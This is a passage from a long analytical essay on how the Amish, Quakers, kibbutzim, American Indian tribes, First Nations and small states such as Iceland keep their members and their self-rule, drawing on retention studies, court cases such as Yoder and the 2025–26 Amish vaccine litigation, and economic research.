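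They argued that parents keep their children Amish by setting them up on farms. About three quarters of the young farm owners they interviewed had got their land from relatives, and as land prices rose, fewer parents could help. This fits the club model, since people who leave lose access to cheap land from relatives. But the 2% is about two people out of 108, and many of the "other men" were retired farmers, so the 5.7 is weak evidence.

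Greksa and Korbin thought the settlements might differ because the studies were done at different times, or because farming mattered less in Geauga to begin with. They report that no single occupation had the most prestige there, as long as a man could support his family. Together the two studies suggest that a settlement can replace farming with other work, but that young people who expect to farm are more likely to leave if their parents can't provide them with a farm.

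Stricter communities also tend to keep more of their members. In Ohio in 2005, the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97% of their children, the Old Order 86% and the more liberal New Order 60%. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* (Hickey, 2011) reports these figures, which Charles Hurst and David McConnell collected.

This pattern fits Iannaccone's theory, but it could have other causes. Young people from the strictest churches are the least prepared for life outside, and their churches teach that leaving leads to hell. Someone from a more liberal church may be able to join a nearby Mennonite congregation, sometimes with their parents' quiet approval. That person counts as having left the Amish but may live much as before. Closer parental supervision probably doesn't explain the pattern, because Hickey reports that the stricter groups give their teenagers more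 freedom during Rumspringa.

### What the high school ban did

Wang tried to separate these explanations using the 1972 exemption. In his version of the club model, the Amish forbid high school partly because people who could earn a lot outside will spend less time on the church. When states forced Amish children to attend, a boy who wanted more education could get it and still join the church. After the exemption, the church could enforce its own rule, so he had to choose between high school and membership.

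American census forms record the language people speak at home but not their religion, so Wang counted people as Amish if they lived with other speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, and as formerly Amish if they spoke it but lived only with people who didn't. He then compared men born before 1958 with men born in 1958 or later, who turned 14 in time to benefit from the ruling.

The exemption cut the schooling of Amish men by about 10 to 13 months. Men in the exempted group were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to have left. Hourly pay among Amish men fell by 20% to 34%, far more than losing a year of schooling would normally cause. Wang inferred that the men who left were those with the best earning prospects.

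If he is right, the ban at first pushed people out, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Amish keep their members by leaving them unqualified for anything else. But his way of identifying former Amish is unreliable. It misses everyone who stopped speaking Pennsylvania Dutch or married another speaker, and it includes some conservative Mennonites. Men with less English schooling might also keep speaking Pennsylvania Dutch for longer after they leave, which would make them easier to find in the census and make it look as if more people were leaving.

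Other researchers have struggled with the same problem. While Wang relied mainly on language, Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, combined language with farming and the lack of a telephone to look for Amish households in a national survey. They then checked the results against a large database of Amish records.

The Geauga figures also support the opposite conclusion, because the men and women born between 1958 and 1967 were the least likely to leave. Wang acknowledges the long decline and suggests that Amish schools later made outside careers less attractive to able children, so fewer of them had a reason to leave. He had no data on who attended which school, so this is a guess.

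### Why the Quakers changed

Around 1800, American Quakers lived rather like the Amish do now. They dressed plainly, refused to fight, said "thee" to one another and expelled members who broke their rules. Over the following century, most Quaker communities relaxed those rules to keep their young people, while others refused and died out. Most Quakers today no longer live in a way that sets them apart.

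The Amish are lenient with teenagers and strict with baptised adults. Hickey, a historian of the Quakers, thinks the Quakers handled membership backwards. Quaker children were members from birth and the Quakers don't practise baptism, so those children never had to decide to join. As teenagers, they could be expelled for breaking the rules. But those who were expelled often stayed close to their family and friends, and many found they had lost little and gained a lot of freedom.

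Hickey doesn't claim that adult baptism would have saved the old Quaker way of life. Quakers spoke English and lived much more like their neighbours than the Amish do today, so leaving was easier for them. He also notes that few historians have studied why young people left particular Quaker communities.

Amish history gives another reason to be cautious about comparing the Amish with the Quakers. In the decades after 1862, most Amish congregations sided with change in a long dispute over tradition, and nearly all of those eventually merged with the Mennonites. They had baptised adults, just as the traditionalists did. Today's Amish mostly descend from the traditionalist minority, so the comparison leaves out the many Amish who changed as the Quakers did.

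Shunning isn't enough to keep members either. Jehovah's Witnesses shun former members, but 66% of Americans raised in the group no longer identify with it, according to survey data in *Grieving the Living*. The group stays large by recruiting, and 65% of its American adults are converts. Witness children usually attend ordinary schools and speak the same language as their neighbors, so they can build a life outside more easily than Amish children.

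Some people who left the Amish were not cut off from their families. When Ericksen and colleagues asked mothers in Lancaster how often they saw their grown children, 34% of those who had left visited at least once a week, compared with 41% of those who had stayed. The leavers were older and lived farther away, and they visited more often than Amish children of the same age and distance would have. The sample included only 38 leavers, most people who left Lancaster's Amish joined a related church, and some had never been baptised. Even so, families may treat leavers much less harshly than the rule on shunning requires.

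### How the kibbutzim lost their equality

Kibbutzim are Israeli communities, the earliest founded around 1910, whose members traditionally owned everything together. A kibbutz gave its dentist and its dishwasher the same standard of living. This creates a different membership problem from the Amish one, because the members with the most to gain by leaving are those whose income supports everyone else.

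Suppose a kibbutz has nine members who each produce 1 and an engineer who produces 5. If they share equally, each gets 1.4. The engineer could earn 5 elsewhere, and if he leaves, the others drop to 1 each. Ran Abramitzky's *The Limits of Equality* (2008) followed individuals between the Israeli censuses of 1983 and 1995 and found this kind of loss in kibbutzim, where educated and skilled members were more likely than others to leave.

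Equal sharing nevertheless lasted for most of the twentieth century. Abramitzky attributes much of this to shared property and ideology. Members had no savings of their own and couldn't take their part of the kibbutz's wealth with them, so leaving a prosperous kibbutz was expensive. The founders also believed in equality strongly enough to accept a lower income for it, though their children and grandchildren tended to believe in it less.

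When Israel brought down very high inflation in the mid-1980s, interest rates rose and many kibbutzim couldn't repay their loans. Members of a kibbutz deep in debt had much less to lose by leaving. In the 1990s, jobs at technology companies in the cities gave skilled members even more reason to leave. Most kibbutzim eventually let members' pay depend partly on their jobs, while keeping some support for those who earned least. Kibbutzim that had stayed richer or more ideological generally stayed more equal.

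The members discussed these changes and voted for them without orders from outside, so the kibbutzim kept governing themselves while giving up much of what they had set out to protect. They may have had little choice, since they would have lost more skilled members by rejecting the changes.

The Amish avoid much of this because they share labour and emergency costs but not ordinary income. When a talented Amish builder leaves, his neighbours lose his help at barn raisings, but their own earnings stay about the same. In Iannaccone's model, they may even gain from his departure if he had been too busy earning money to help. A community that shares its members' time can therefore often let its best earners go, although they are the members an income-sharing community has most reason to worry about losing.

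### Whether members are free to leave

A high retention rate may mean that people like their lives or that they can't leave. Hickey's explanation for the rise in Amish retention includes both. He thinks the outside world has moved further from Amish values, with more divorce and easier access to pornography, for example. He also thinks an eighth-grade education prepares people less and less for outside jobs, which makes leaving "a much bigger leap than it used to be".

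The Geauga evidence suggests that people don't stay only because leaving is hard. Factory jobs gave young men a wage, some work experience and non-Amish acquaintances, which should have made leaving easier, yet few of them left. Greksa and Korbin suggest that these men had seen both ways of life and preferred their own, but they didn't ask the men why they stayed. Over the same decades, outside employers were also requiring more and more schooling, so people may have stayed willingly even though leaving would have been hard.

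In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights they can't use until they grow up, such as the right to choose a career or a religion. Adults can violate these rights by closing off the choices before the child is old enough to make them. He discussed the Amish case directly. He held that an education should leave a child with as many options as possible, and that an upbringing that prepares someone for only one kind of life doesn't do this.

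Every upbringing closes some options. An Amish child of 14 can often speak two languages and handle a horse, and a child raised in a suburb will find it very hard to become an Amish farmer at 25. Nobody can count all the lives open to each of them. Feinberg's argument for keeping a child's future open is stronger when it concerns specific skills that many different lives require, such as the maths and English that most employers expect. In 2015, more than 50 former Haredim sued the Israeli state because, they said, it had let their schools leave them without these skills, which they needed to find work.

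Chandran Kukathas defended groups like the Amish in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He argued that a community has authority over its members only because they go along with it. In his view, the state shouldn't make the community more liberal, but members must be free to leave, and the wider society must be willing to take them in. He thought members could be free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by doing so, just as an executive who would lose a fortune by resigning is still free to resign.

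The executive chose the job as an adult, knowing roughly what they would lose by leaving. Amish baptism is fairly similar, because people join after some years of relative freedom and know that the church shuns those who break their promise. The disadvantages of a short education are much harder to defend this way, because the parents and the church impose them on a child who has not agreed to anything.

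Susan Okin thought the freedom to leave a community was least useful to the people who most needed it. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), she argued that many minority groups control women more closely than men, often at home where outsiders don't see it, and that group rights can strengthen that control. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she argued that girls in such groups often get less education, marry earlier and grow up believing that they should obey, so they may hardly consider leaving. She added that a woman may love her community and want to change it, and that the freedom to leave doesn't help her do that.

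The Amish evidence on this is mixed. Men were about twice as likely as women to leave Elkhart-LaGrange, as Okin might have predicted. In Geauga the rates were nearly equal, at 8.5% for men and 8.0% for women. But similar rates don't prove that women were as free to leave as men, because more women than men may have wanted to. Amish girls get the same eight years of school as boys, so unequal schooling can't explain a difference, but a mother with six children and no income of her own is in a very different position from a single man who can build houses.

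The state could help meet Kukathas's requirement that the wider society be open to leavers without changing any Amish rule, by paying for adults to finish high school and helping them with housing for the first year. Such a programme would also help to settle whether members stay because they are content or because leaving is too hard. If many more people left settlements where it was available than left similar settlements without it, the difficulty of leaving had been keeping them in. If hardly anyone used it, that would be better evidence of contentment than the 85% retention rate is.

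## Legal self-rule inside a stronger state

Amish children can leave school at 14 because American law lets them. Their churches could not have arranged this alone, and other judges might have refused it. Every community inside a much stronger state depends on such permission, since its own rules have little effect if the state forbids people to follow them.

American law offers two different kinds of protection. A *religious exemption* excuses a religious group from a law that binds everyone else. One exemption allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to keep their children out of the last two years of compulsory school. *Tribal sovereignty* is the power of American Indian nations to govern themselves, which the United States recognises but also limits. The Navajo Nation runs its own courts, collects taxes and regulates businesses on a reservation where more than 175,000 of its citizens live.

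### A five-dollar fine in Wisconsin

Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. In 1968 three Amish fathers in Green County kept their 14- and 15-year-olds at home after eighth grade, and a court fined each man $5. The Amish generally avoid lawsuits, so a committee of sympathetic outsiders, led by a Lutheran pastor, found them a lawyer. The case, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, reached the US Supreme Court, which ruled for the fathers in 1972.

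Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the Amish objection to high school was religious and not just a preference for country life. He thought high school would press Amish teenagers to give up their way of life at the age when they would otherwise be learning it. Wisconsin therefore needed an extremely strong reason to require them to attend, and he didn't think it had one. The teenagers were learning farm and household work from their parents, and Amish adults mostly supported themselves, so he thought two more years in a classroom would achieve little.

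Burger added that few other groups could make such a case. He relied on the Amish record of nearly three centuries of hard work and respect for the law, so the exemption depended partly on outsiders approving of how the Amish live. A Haredi community in which many men study full-time on public money would have had more trouble persuading him, however sincere its beliefs.

Justice William Douglas agreed with the majority only about Yoder's daughter Frieda, who had testified that she shared her father's objection. Nobody had asked the other two children. Douglas anticipated Feinberg's worry about closing off a child's future, but his partial dissent didn't change the result.

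### What Smith changed

Alfred Smith lost his job as a drug counsellor in Oregon in the 1980s after he took peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a ceremony of the Native American Church. Oregon refused him unemployment benefits because peyote was illegal. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Supreme Court sided with Oregon and made religious exemptions from general laws much harder to win.

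Since then, judges have started by asking whether a law is neutral and generally applicable. A law fails this test if lawmakers aimed it at religion, if it treats comparable non-religious conduct better, or if it lets officials decide case by case whose reasons for an exemption are good enough. If the law passes, the government needs only a rational reason for it and nearly always wins. Otherwise, the government must satisfy "strict scrutiny" by showing that the law is narrowly tailored to serve an interest of the highest importance, and it often loses.

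Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that applying the hard test to every law that burdens religion would be "courting anarchy". He gave compulsory vaccination as an example of a law that would be challenged. He left *Yoder* standing, reasoning that it had combined religious freedom with parents' right to direct their children's education.

Lawmakers can still grant exemptions that judges won't. In 1982 an Amish carpenter, Edwin Lee, lost a Supreme Court case over social security taxes for his Amish workers, but in 1988 Congress exempted Amish employers and their Amish employees. Congress also protected the ceremonial use of peyote by members of recognised tribes in 1994. It tried to restore the stricter test for all laws in 1993, but in 1997 the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't impose it on the states. An Amish group that objects to a state law therefore depends heavily on the goodwill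 of that state's legislature.

### Amish schools and the measles vaccine

New York's legislature created a religious exemption from school vaccination in 1966 and repealed it in June 2019. New York had just been at the centre of the country's worst measles outbreak in more than 25 years. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reported in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026) that the share of pupils in private and religious schools using the exemption had risen from 0.54% to 1.53%. It reached as much as 20% in six Rockland County schools.

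The outbreak spread mostly in ultra-Orthodox neighbourhoods, so the Amish lost their exemption largely because of what happened in another religious community. The repeal passed the Assembly by 84 to 61 and the Senate by 36 to 26, and would have failed if six of the senators who supported it had voted against it.

New York officials audited three Amish schools in late 2021, found unvaccinated pupils and fined the schools a total of $118,000. The state called this conservative, and its rules did allow much larger fines. A school can be fined up to $2,000 for each day an unvaccinated child attends after a 14-day grace period, so a single pupil could cost it $332,000 in a 180-day school year (166 × $2,000). The schools and several parents sued, saying that learning in a group is a vital part of Amish children's spiritual development and that the fines would close their schools. New York allows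 unvaccinated children to study at home, but the parents refused that too.

They lost in the trial court in 2024 and in the Second Circuit in March 2025. The Supreme Court then ruled 6–3 in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* for Maryland parents who wanted to withdraw their young children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The justices read *Yoder* as a general rule, though some lower courts had treated it as a special case about the Amish. If a law burdens parents as Wisconsin's did, by substantially interfering with a child's religious development, it must pass strict scrutiny even if it is neutral.

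On 8 December 2025 the Supreme Court vacated the ruling against the Amish schools and told the Second Circuit to reconsider it in light of *Mahmoud*. It gave no further explanation. The Amish had also asked the justices to reconsider *Smith*, according to SCOTUSblog's *Miller v. McDonald*, but the order did not address that request.

In *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR as Doctrinal Signal*, the law professor Zalman Rothschild (2026) noted that before this order, the Supreme Court had never set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions. He thought the order made sense only if the justices believed *Mahmoud* might apply outside the classroom. In his view, it is hard to teach children that refusing vaccines is a religious duty "while injecting them with vaccines".

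On 30 June 2026 the Second Circuit ruled against the Amish again. It held that New York's vaccination law doesn't control what children learn or require them to affirm any belief. The parents had argued that a vaccination is worse than an unwanted lesson, because they can answer a lesson at home but can't undo an injection. The judges replied that this showed a heavier burden, but that the test in *Mahmoud* depends on the kind of burden. They compared it to a large fine, which can be worse than a night in jail but is still not imprisonment.

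That distinction is workable, but it protects the Amish in an odd way. A state may not be allowed to make their children sit through a storybook, but it can fine their school heavily enough to close it. Rothschild's point about the injection also has some force, because refusing it is part of how these parents raise their children.

The public health argument is strong, however. The Amish said that their small, remote communities posed little risk compared with all the children in New York who are unvaccinated for medical reasons. The court answered that the legislature was worried about schools where almost nobody is vaccinated, and that measles, whooping cough and other diseases had recently spread in some Amish communities. Lawmakers had heard that health officials traced 44 measles cases to one child with a religious exemption. If New York grants this exemption and an outbreak follows,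 some of the harm will fall on people who never agreed to the risk, whereas any harm from the 1972 decision in Wisconsin v. Yoder fell mostly on Amish children, who would have less schooling.

The Amish have asked the Supreme Court to take the case again. Observer Today's *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court* (2026) explains that they want relief for themselves, not a ruling that strikes down the law for everyone. The petition was pending in late October, and no news outlet appears to have reported a decision by early December.

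On 3 December the justices ruled on a similar request from a father in Maine, which had also repealed its religious exemption in 2019. James Childs, who objects to some vaccines because of his Christian beliefs, could not enrol his son in eighth grade and was paying for remote lessons. He asked for an emergency order to admit the boy while his lawsuit continued. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) records that the Court refused without giving reasons, and that Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have granted the request.

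NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) calls the ruling a notable break in a run of decisions that expanded religious rights. It is a mildly bad sign for the Amish. But the Court rarely grants emergency orders of this kind, and refusing one doesn't settle who is right. Only four justices need to vote to hear the Amish case, and some may prefer to consider the issue with full arguments.

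### Treaties and "domestic dependent nations"

In April 2020 the Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe set up checkpoints on roads into its South Dakota reservation to slow the spread of Covid-19. Governor Kristi Noem demanded that it remove them, and the tribe refused. The tribe was making its own health rule, whereas the Amish argued that they deserved to be excused from one.

| | Religious exemption | Tribal sovereignty |
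|---|---|---|
| What it gives | Freedom from one particular rule | Power to make and enforce many rules |
| Legal basis | The Constitution's protection of religion, or a law that grants the exemption | Treaties, the Constitution and acts of Congress |
| Who can use it | People with a sincere religious objection | The government of a recognised nation |
| Who can end it | Legislators or later judges | Congress |

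This power is older than the United States. Britain dealt with Indian peoples as nations, and the new American government continued to make treaties with them. According to Cornell and Kalt, a nation typically placed itself under American jurisdiction in exchange for a reservation of land and recognition of its authority there. Many agreed under military threat or after being deceived. Congress stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871, but American courts still treat the old ones as binding.

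The US Supreme Court defined the legal status of Native American tribes in two cases about the Cherokee, whose land Georgia wanted. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that tribes weren't foreign countries and called them "domestic dependent nations". He compared their relationship with the United States to that of a ward with a guardian. This gave tribes a recognised political standing but put the United States in charge of it. A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land.

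The ruling in the Cherokee's favor did them very little good. Georgia ignored it, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1835 a small faction signed a treaty giving up the land, over the protests of the elected Cherokee government. The army forced out most of the remaining Cherokee in 1838, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died.

Tribes are better protected against states today than against Congress. An 1867 treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche barred anyone from taking more of their land without the consent of three quarters of the adult men. Congress later opened the reservation to settlers without that consent. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress had "plenary", or full, power over tribal affairs and could break a treaty by passing a law. Judges are now more willing to review what Congress does, and they require it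 to state clearly that it means to override a treaty, but Congress can still override one.

Within those limits, a tribe's powers are broadly similar to those of an American state. Tribes decide who their citizens are, write constitutions, run schools and judge civil disputes. They can't keep an army, issue currency or make agreements with foreign countries. Since 1978 they have also been unable to prosecute most non-Indians who commit crimes on their land, which is a serious gap for a government that is supposed to keep its people safe. (Congress has restored that power for some offences, including domestic violence.)

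Gambling law shows how the courts and Congress can disagree about tribal self-rule. In the 1980s the Supreme Court held that states couldn't impose their gambling rules on reservations, because a tribe is a neighbouring jurisdiction, not part of the state around it. Congress responded in 1988 by requiring a tribe to reach an agreement with the state before opening a full casino. The tribes kept a valuable business, but they now had to negotiate with the states to run it in full.

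### Termination and the 1975 Act

In August 1953 Congress resolved to free Indians from federal supervision as quickly as possible and make them subject to the same laws as other citizens. Supporters described this as equality. In practice, Congress ended its recognition of tribes one at a time, along with their federal services and the special protection of their land. Over the following years it terminated more than 100 tribes and bands, most of them small.

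The Menominee of Wisconsin were among the largest tribes to lose federal recognition under the termination policy. They owned a big forest and a sawmill that employed many of them, so officials considered them ready to manage alone. When termination took effect in 1961, their reservation became a county that had to pay for its own roads, police and welfare from a tiny tax base. The hospital closed, and the company that now held the tribe's land began selling lakeside plots to outsiders to raise money. Menominee activists, including Ada Deer, campaigned against this, and in 1973 Congress restored the tribe's federal recognition.

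Congress ended federal recognition of the Klamath of Oregon in 1954 and sold most of their forest. It restored recognition in 1986 but did not return the land. Alfred Smith, who lost the peyote case, was Klamath, so he saw both kinds of protection fail.

The termination policy is the nearest thing to an experiment in removing sovereignty, though Congress chose which tribes to terminate and nobody collected good comparison data. The Menominee case is still persuasive because the people, the forest and the sawmill stayed the same, yet conditions got much worse within a few years of the legal change.

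President Richard Nixon rejected termination in 1970 and proposed that tribes take over federal programs without losing federal support. Congress enacted this proposal as the Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act of 1975. If the federal government spends $4 million a year on a reservation clinic, for example, the Act lets the tribe ask to run the clinic itself. Officials must hand over the $4 million unless they can show one of a few permitted reasons for refusing, such as that patients would get unsatisfactory care. The tribe can then hire its own staff and reorganise the service. Later amendments also require the government to pay certain overheads.

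The Act let the tribe make the decisions, but Congress still controls the money. A tribe that runs its own clinic governs itself more than one that has to take complaints about waiting times to a federal office, but both clinics would close if the $4 million stopped coming.

### What happened when tribes took charge

Cornell and Kalt report that real income per person grew by 30% between 1990 and 2000 on reservations without casinos and by 36% on those with them, compared with 11% for the United States as a whole. The figures leave out Oklahoma. The small difference between the first two numbers suggests that casinos were not the main cause of the growth. Federal spending on Indian affairs doesn't explain it either, because that spending had peaked in real terms in the mid-1970s.

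Incomes on reservations were very low at the start of the 1990s and still less than half the American average at the end. If they were 45% of the average in 2000 and both kept growing at their 1990s rates, reservations without casinos would need about 50 more years to catch up.

A comparison like this can show that self-government didn't prevent growth, but not that it caused it. The 1975 Act was 15 years old when the period began, and the tribes took over programs gradually, so there is no clear before and after. The 1990s were also a good decade for low-paid workers generally. Casino money can reach tribes without casinos through jobs and revenue sharing, which would make the two groups look more alike.

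Comparisons between tribes give better evidence about the cause. Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves's *Bureaucrats and Indians* (1994), the forestry study that linked tribal management to more timber and better prices, compares people doing the same job and tests a specific reason for the difference. A federal forester gets the same salary whatever price the tribe's timber sells for, while a forester who works for the tribe answers to the people who own the trees. However, the tribes in the study chose whether to take over management, so other differences between them may explain some of the result.

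### Constitutions that fit and bands forced together

Self-government has gone much better for some tribes than for others. In *Where's the Glue?*, Cornell and Kalt (2000) looked for what separated them in the early stages of growth. The successful tribes tended to have constitutions that divided power between branches of government and matched local ideas of who has the right to rule. Cornell and Kalt found little evidence that natural resources or an educated workforce were the key.

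Their best-known contrast is between two peoples who got similar boilerplate constitutions in the 1930s, each of which created a powerful elected chairman. The Western Apache had traditionally followed strong individual leaders, and the new arrangement worked fairly well on the White Mountain Apache reservation in Arizona. The Lakota had traditionally divided authority among councils and several kinds of leader. At Pine Ridge in South Dakota, home of the Oglala Lakota, many people never accepted that one chairman should have so much power, and political fights repeatedly disrupted the government and its businesses. Some of the Pueblo peoples of New Mexico do well under unelected religious leaders, so a government doesn't need modern democratic forms to work well.

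"Fit" is a judgement, and a researcher who already knows that Pine Ridge is poor will easily find a mismatch there. The argument is appealing, but it would be more convincing if someone had recorded their judgement of fit before knowing how each tribe fared.

Christian Dippel's *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development* (2014) largely avoids this problem. In the nineteenth century the government forced some bands that had governed themselves separately to share a reservation. Other bands got their own reservation or shared one with bands that already had the same government. Dippel classified reservations using historical records of how each people had organised itself, so their present wealth couldn't influence the classification. Income per person today is about 30% lower on reservations that forced separate bands together than on comparable reservations that didn't.

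Officials might have forced together bands that were already weaker, so Dippel also used the gold and silver rushes. When miners wanted a people's homeland, the government had more reason to clear it and force several bands onto one reservation. The location of ore has nothing to do with how well a band cooperates. Reservations combined because of mining are also poorer, by at least as much, which makes the combination a likelier cause than some older weakness. This method could mislead if mining rushes harmed people's descendants in other ways, such as through more violence or worse land. Dippel tried to allow for this, but nobody can rule it out completely.

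Most of the gap opened after the late 1980s, when tribal governments were taking over decisions from federal officials. When those officials were in charge, it mattered less whether the bands on a reservation could agree. Self-government made old divisions more harmful, including those the federal government had created.

There is also evidence that less self-government can raise incomes. A 1953 law gave some states authority over crimes and civil disputes on reservations without the tribes' consent. Terry Anderson and Dominic Parker, in *Sovereignty, Credible Commitments, and Economic Prosperity on American Indian Reservations* (2008), found that incomes grew faster where state courts had taken over. They suggest that outside businesses invest more readily when they can enforce contracts in a court they know. Later work by Valentina Dimitrova-Grajzl and colleagues (2014) linked the same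 law to more crime and lower incomes, so its effect on incomes is unsettled. If self-government does lower incomes, sovereignty would be hard to defend on income alone, but a tribe could still reasonably accept being a little poorer in return for judging its own disputes.

Income also doesn't measure whether a people has kept what it cares about. The Mississippi Choctaw and the White Mountain Apache both governed themselves, built businesses and had relatively successful economies, but the Apache language was in much more trouble. In the 2000 census, 63% of adults on the Mississippi Choctaw reservation spoke a language other than English at home, as did 64% of everyone aged five and over, so children were using it about as much as adults. Among the White Mountain Apache, 73% of adults did, but only 59% of everyone aged five and over. If a third of that larger group were under 18, only about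 31% of the children spoke a language other than English at home.

### Youth suicide in British Columbia

Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde wanted a measure closer to people's wellbeing, so in *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998) they examined suicides between 1987 and 1992 in 196 First Nations, the recognised Indigenous communities of British Columbia. Suicide was far more common among young Indigenous people in the province than among other young people. But rates varied enormously between communities, and more than half had no youth suicides in that period.

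Chandler and Lalonde noted whether each community had any of six things:

- a history of pressing claims to its traditional land
- a degree of legal self-government
- control of its schools
- control of its health services
- control of its police or fire services
- a building set aside for cultural activities

Researchers regarded six markers as signs that a community was keeping control of its past and future. In communities with none of the six, the youth suicide rate was about 138 per 100,000 a year. The rate fell as the number of markers rose, and communities with all six had no youth suicides.

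That zero does not prove that self-government prevents suicide, although people often quote it as if it did, because these communities are very small. A community with 100 people aged 15 to 24 and the highest rate, 138 per 100,000, would average 0.69 suicides in five years (100 × 0.00138 × 5), so about half of such communities would have none by chance (e^−0.69). For several communities with 400 young people between them, the chance of none at that rate falls to about 6%. The zero is therefore meaningful only for communities taken together, and even then one or two deaths would have changed it. The gradual fall in the suicide rate across all the communities is better evidence.

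Chandler and Lalonde later repeated the analysis with data for 1993 to 2000 and found much the same pattern. They added two markers, control of child protection services and a high share of women on the governing council, and both were also associated with lower suicide rates. The replication makes it unlikely that the first result was due to chance.

It is much weaker evidence about causes. The same team studied largely the same communities, and a community that was richer, closer to a city or less damaged by earlier policies in 1990 was probably still so in 2000. Any of those advantages could both lower suicide and make it easier to win control of a school. Suicides could also hold back self-rule, because a community that loses several young people is less able to negotiate with the government. The data describe communities, so they can't show whether the young people who died had felt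 cut off from their culture.

A study that followed communities before and after they took over their schools or clinics would be more convincing, especially if a court or a funding formula had decided the timing. These results are a good reason not to obstruct communities that want control of their services, but they don't justify promising that a new cultural centre will save lives.

### What Congress can take away

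American tribes have kept the right to run their own programs since 1975, under presidents and Congresses of both parties. To find out how secure that right was, Cornell and Kalt analysed who had sponsored thousands of bills in Congress since 1970. Republicans had usually been less willing than Democrats to spend money on Indian programs, but for decades both parties supported self-government. Republican support for it dropped sharply from the late 1990s and had not recovered by 2010.

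Sponsoring a bill is an imperfect sign of support, since members of Congress sponsor many bills that they know will fail. The decline also didn't lead to another termination policy. The 1975 Act is still in force, and a Republican Congress recognised the Lumbee in 2025. But a policy is less secure when it depends on a single party, because that party can lose an election.

Money is easier to take away, because Congress doesn't have to repeal a law to do it. In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting $617 million from Bureau of Indian Affairs programs that support tribal self-government and removing nearly 90% of the funding for tribal colleges. Congress rejected most of these cuts in the spending law it passed in January 2026. The tribes kept roughly the support they had before, but they spent much of a year not knowing whether they would.

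Some cuts took effect faster. In February 2025 the administration dismissed about a quarter of the staff at two federal colleges for Native students, Haskell in Kansas and Southwestern Indian Polytechnic Institute in New Mexico. Three tribes and a group of students sued, arguing that the government had not consulted the tribes first. The government also dismissed about 950 employees of the Indian Health Service that month and reversed the decision within hours.

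The Cheyenne River Sioux refused to take down their checkpoints in 2020 and sued the federal government, claiming that officials had used the contract that paid for the tribe's police as leverage by threatening to end it. The checkpoints stayed up until the following year. If the claim is right, the law that let the tribe run its own police also gave the federal government a way to pressure it.

Funding can also stop by accident. When Congress failed to agree on a budget in the winter of 2018–19, the Sault Ste. Marie Chippewa in Michigan went without about $100,000 of federal money a day, The New York Times reported, and used their own funds to keep clinics and food pantries open. A tribe with a profitable casino can do that for a while, but many tribes have no such reserve. Congress later began approving most of the Indian Health Service's money a year in advance, so the agency's clinics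 stayed open during the 43-day shutdown in the autumn of 2025. Tribes have asked for the same arrangement for the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which pays for much of their policing and many of their courts, but Congress has not agreed.

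## How small states bargain, diversify and find protection

Iceland is a sovereign state, so it doesn't need a foreign legislature to fund its police. But it has fewer than 400,000 people, and it pays for most of what it can't make by selling fish, aluminium and hotel rooms to foreigners.

A country as small as Iceland usually can't be self-sufficient, because many things cost about the same to provide for a few people as for many. Suppose a vaccine plant costs $200 million a year to run, however many doses it makes. That comes to a little over $500 for each Icelander, or 59 cents for each of 340 million Americans.

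*The Theory of Shelter* (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, 2018) describes some less obvious weaknesses of small states. A small state has few industries, so a bad year in one can hurt the whole country. Its foreign ministry may lack the staff to study every issue properly, and its students often have to train abroad. Governments can't remove these weaknesses, but they can share out the losses at home, find second suppliers and make deals with bigger states.

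### Compensating people who lose from trade

The political scientist Peter Katzenstein, in *Small States in World Markets* (1985), explained how seven small European countries had become about as rich as the United States while depending on markets they couldn't control. They were Sweden, Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland and Austria. They traded too much to protect their industries with tariffs and couldn't afford to rebuild them by government plan, so they kept their markets open and compensated the people who lost out.

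Suppose freer trade raises exporters' income by 130 and costs shipyard workers 30. The country gains 100, but the workers have good reason to strike or vote for tariffs. If the government taxes the exporters 40 and spends it on pensions and retraining for the workers, the exporters are still ahead by 90 and the workers by 10. But the workers may not trust this deal, because they lose their jobs now and a later government could cut the pensions. In the small European states that Peter Katzenstein studied, national unions, employers and the government bargained with one another year after year, so anyone who broke one deal would get worse terms in the next. He called this "democratic corporatism".

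The Netherlands reached a famous deal of this kind in November 1982, when about one Dutch worker in ten was unemployed and the government was threatening to set wages itself. Union and employers' leaders met in Wassenaar, near The Hague. The unions gave up automatic pay rises for inflation, and the employers agreed to negotiate shorter working weeks. By 2001 unemployment was below 4%. The deal probably deserves only part of the credit. The world economy had also recovered, and many Dutch people without work didn't count as unemployed because they were receiving disability benefits.

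Katzenstein's account has held up only partly. Thorhallsson and Kattel (2012), in *Neo-liberal Small States and Economic Crisis*, argue that the 2008 crash hit Iceland and Estonia particularly hard because they lacked this kind of bargaining. But Ireland's unions, employers and government had been signing national agreements since 1987, and its banks collapsed anyway. A wage agreement doesn't stop a bank from borrowing too much abroad, so the theory seems better at explaining how countries share losses than how they avoid them.

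Schwartz argues in *Small States Rearview* that bargaining in small states needs experts to manage the economy, and that their control helps produce populist revolts. Unions also represent fewer people than they did. In the Netherlands, membership has fallen from about a third of employees in 1980 to well under a fifth.

### Singapore's second, third and fourth sources of water

On the day Singapore left Malaysia in August 1965, the Malaysian prime minister, Tunku Abdul Rahman, told the British high commissioner that Malaysia could threaten to turn off Singapore's water from Johor, the state across the strait, if Singapore's foreign policy went against Malaysian interests.

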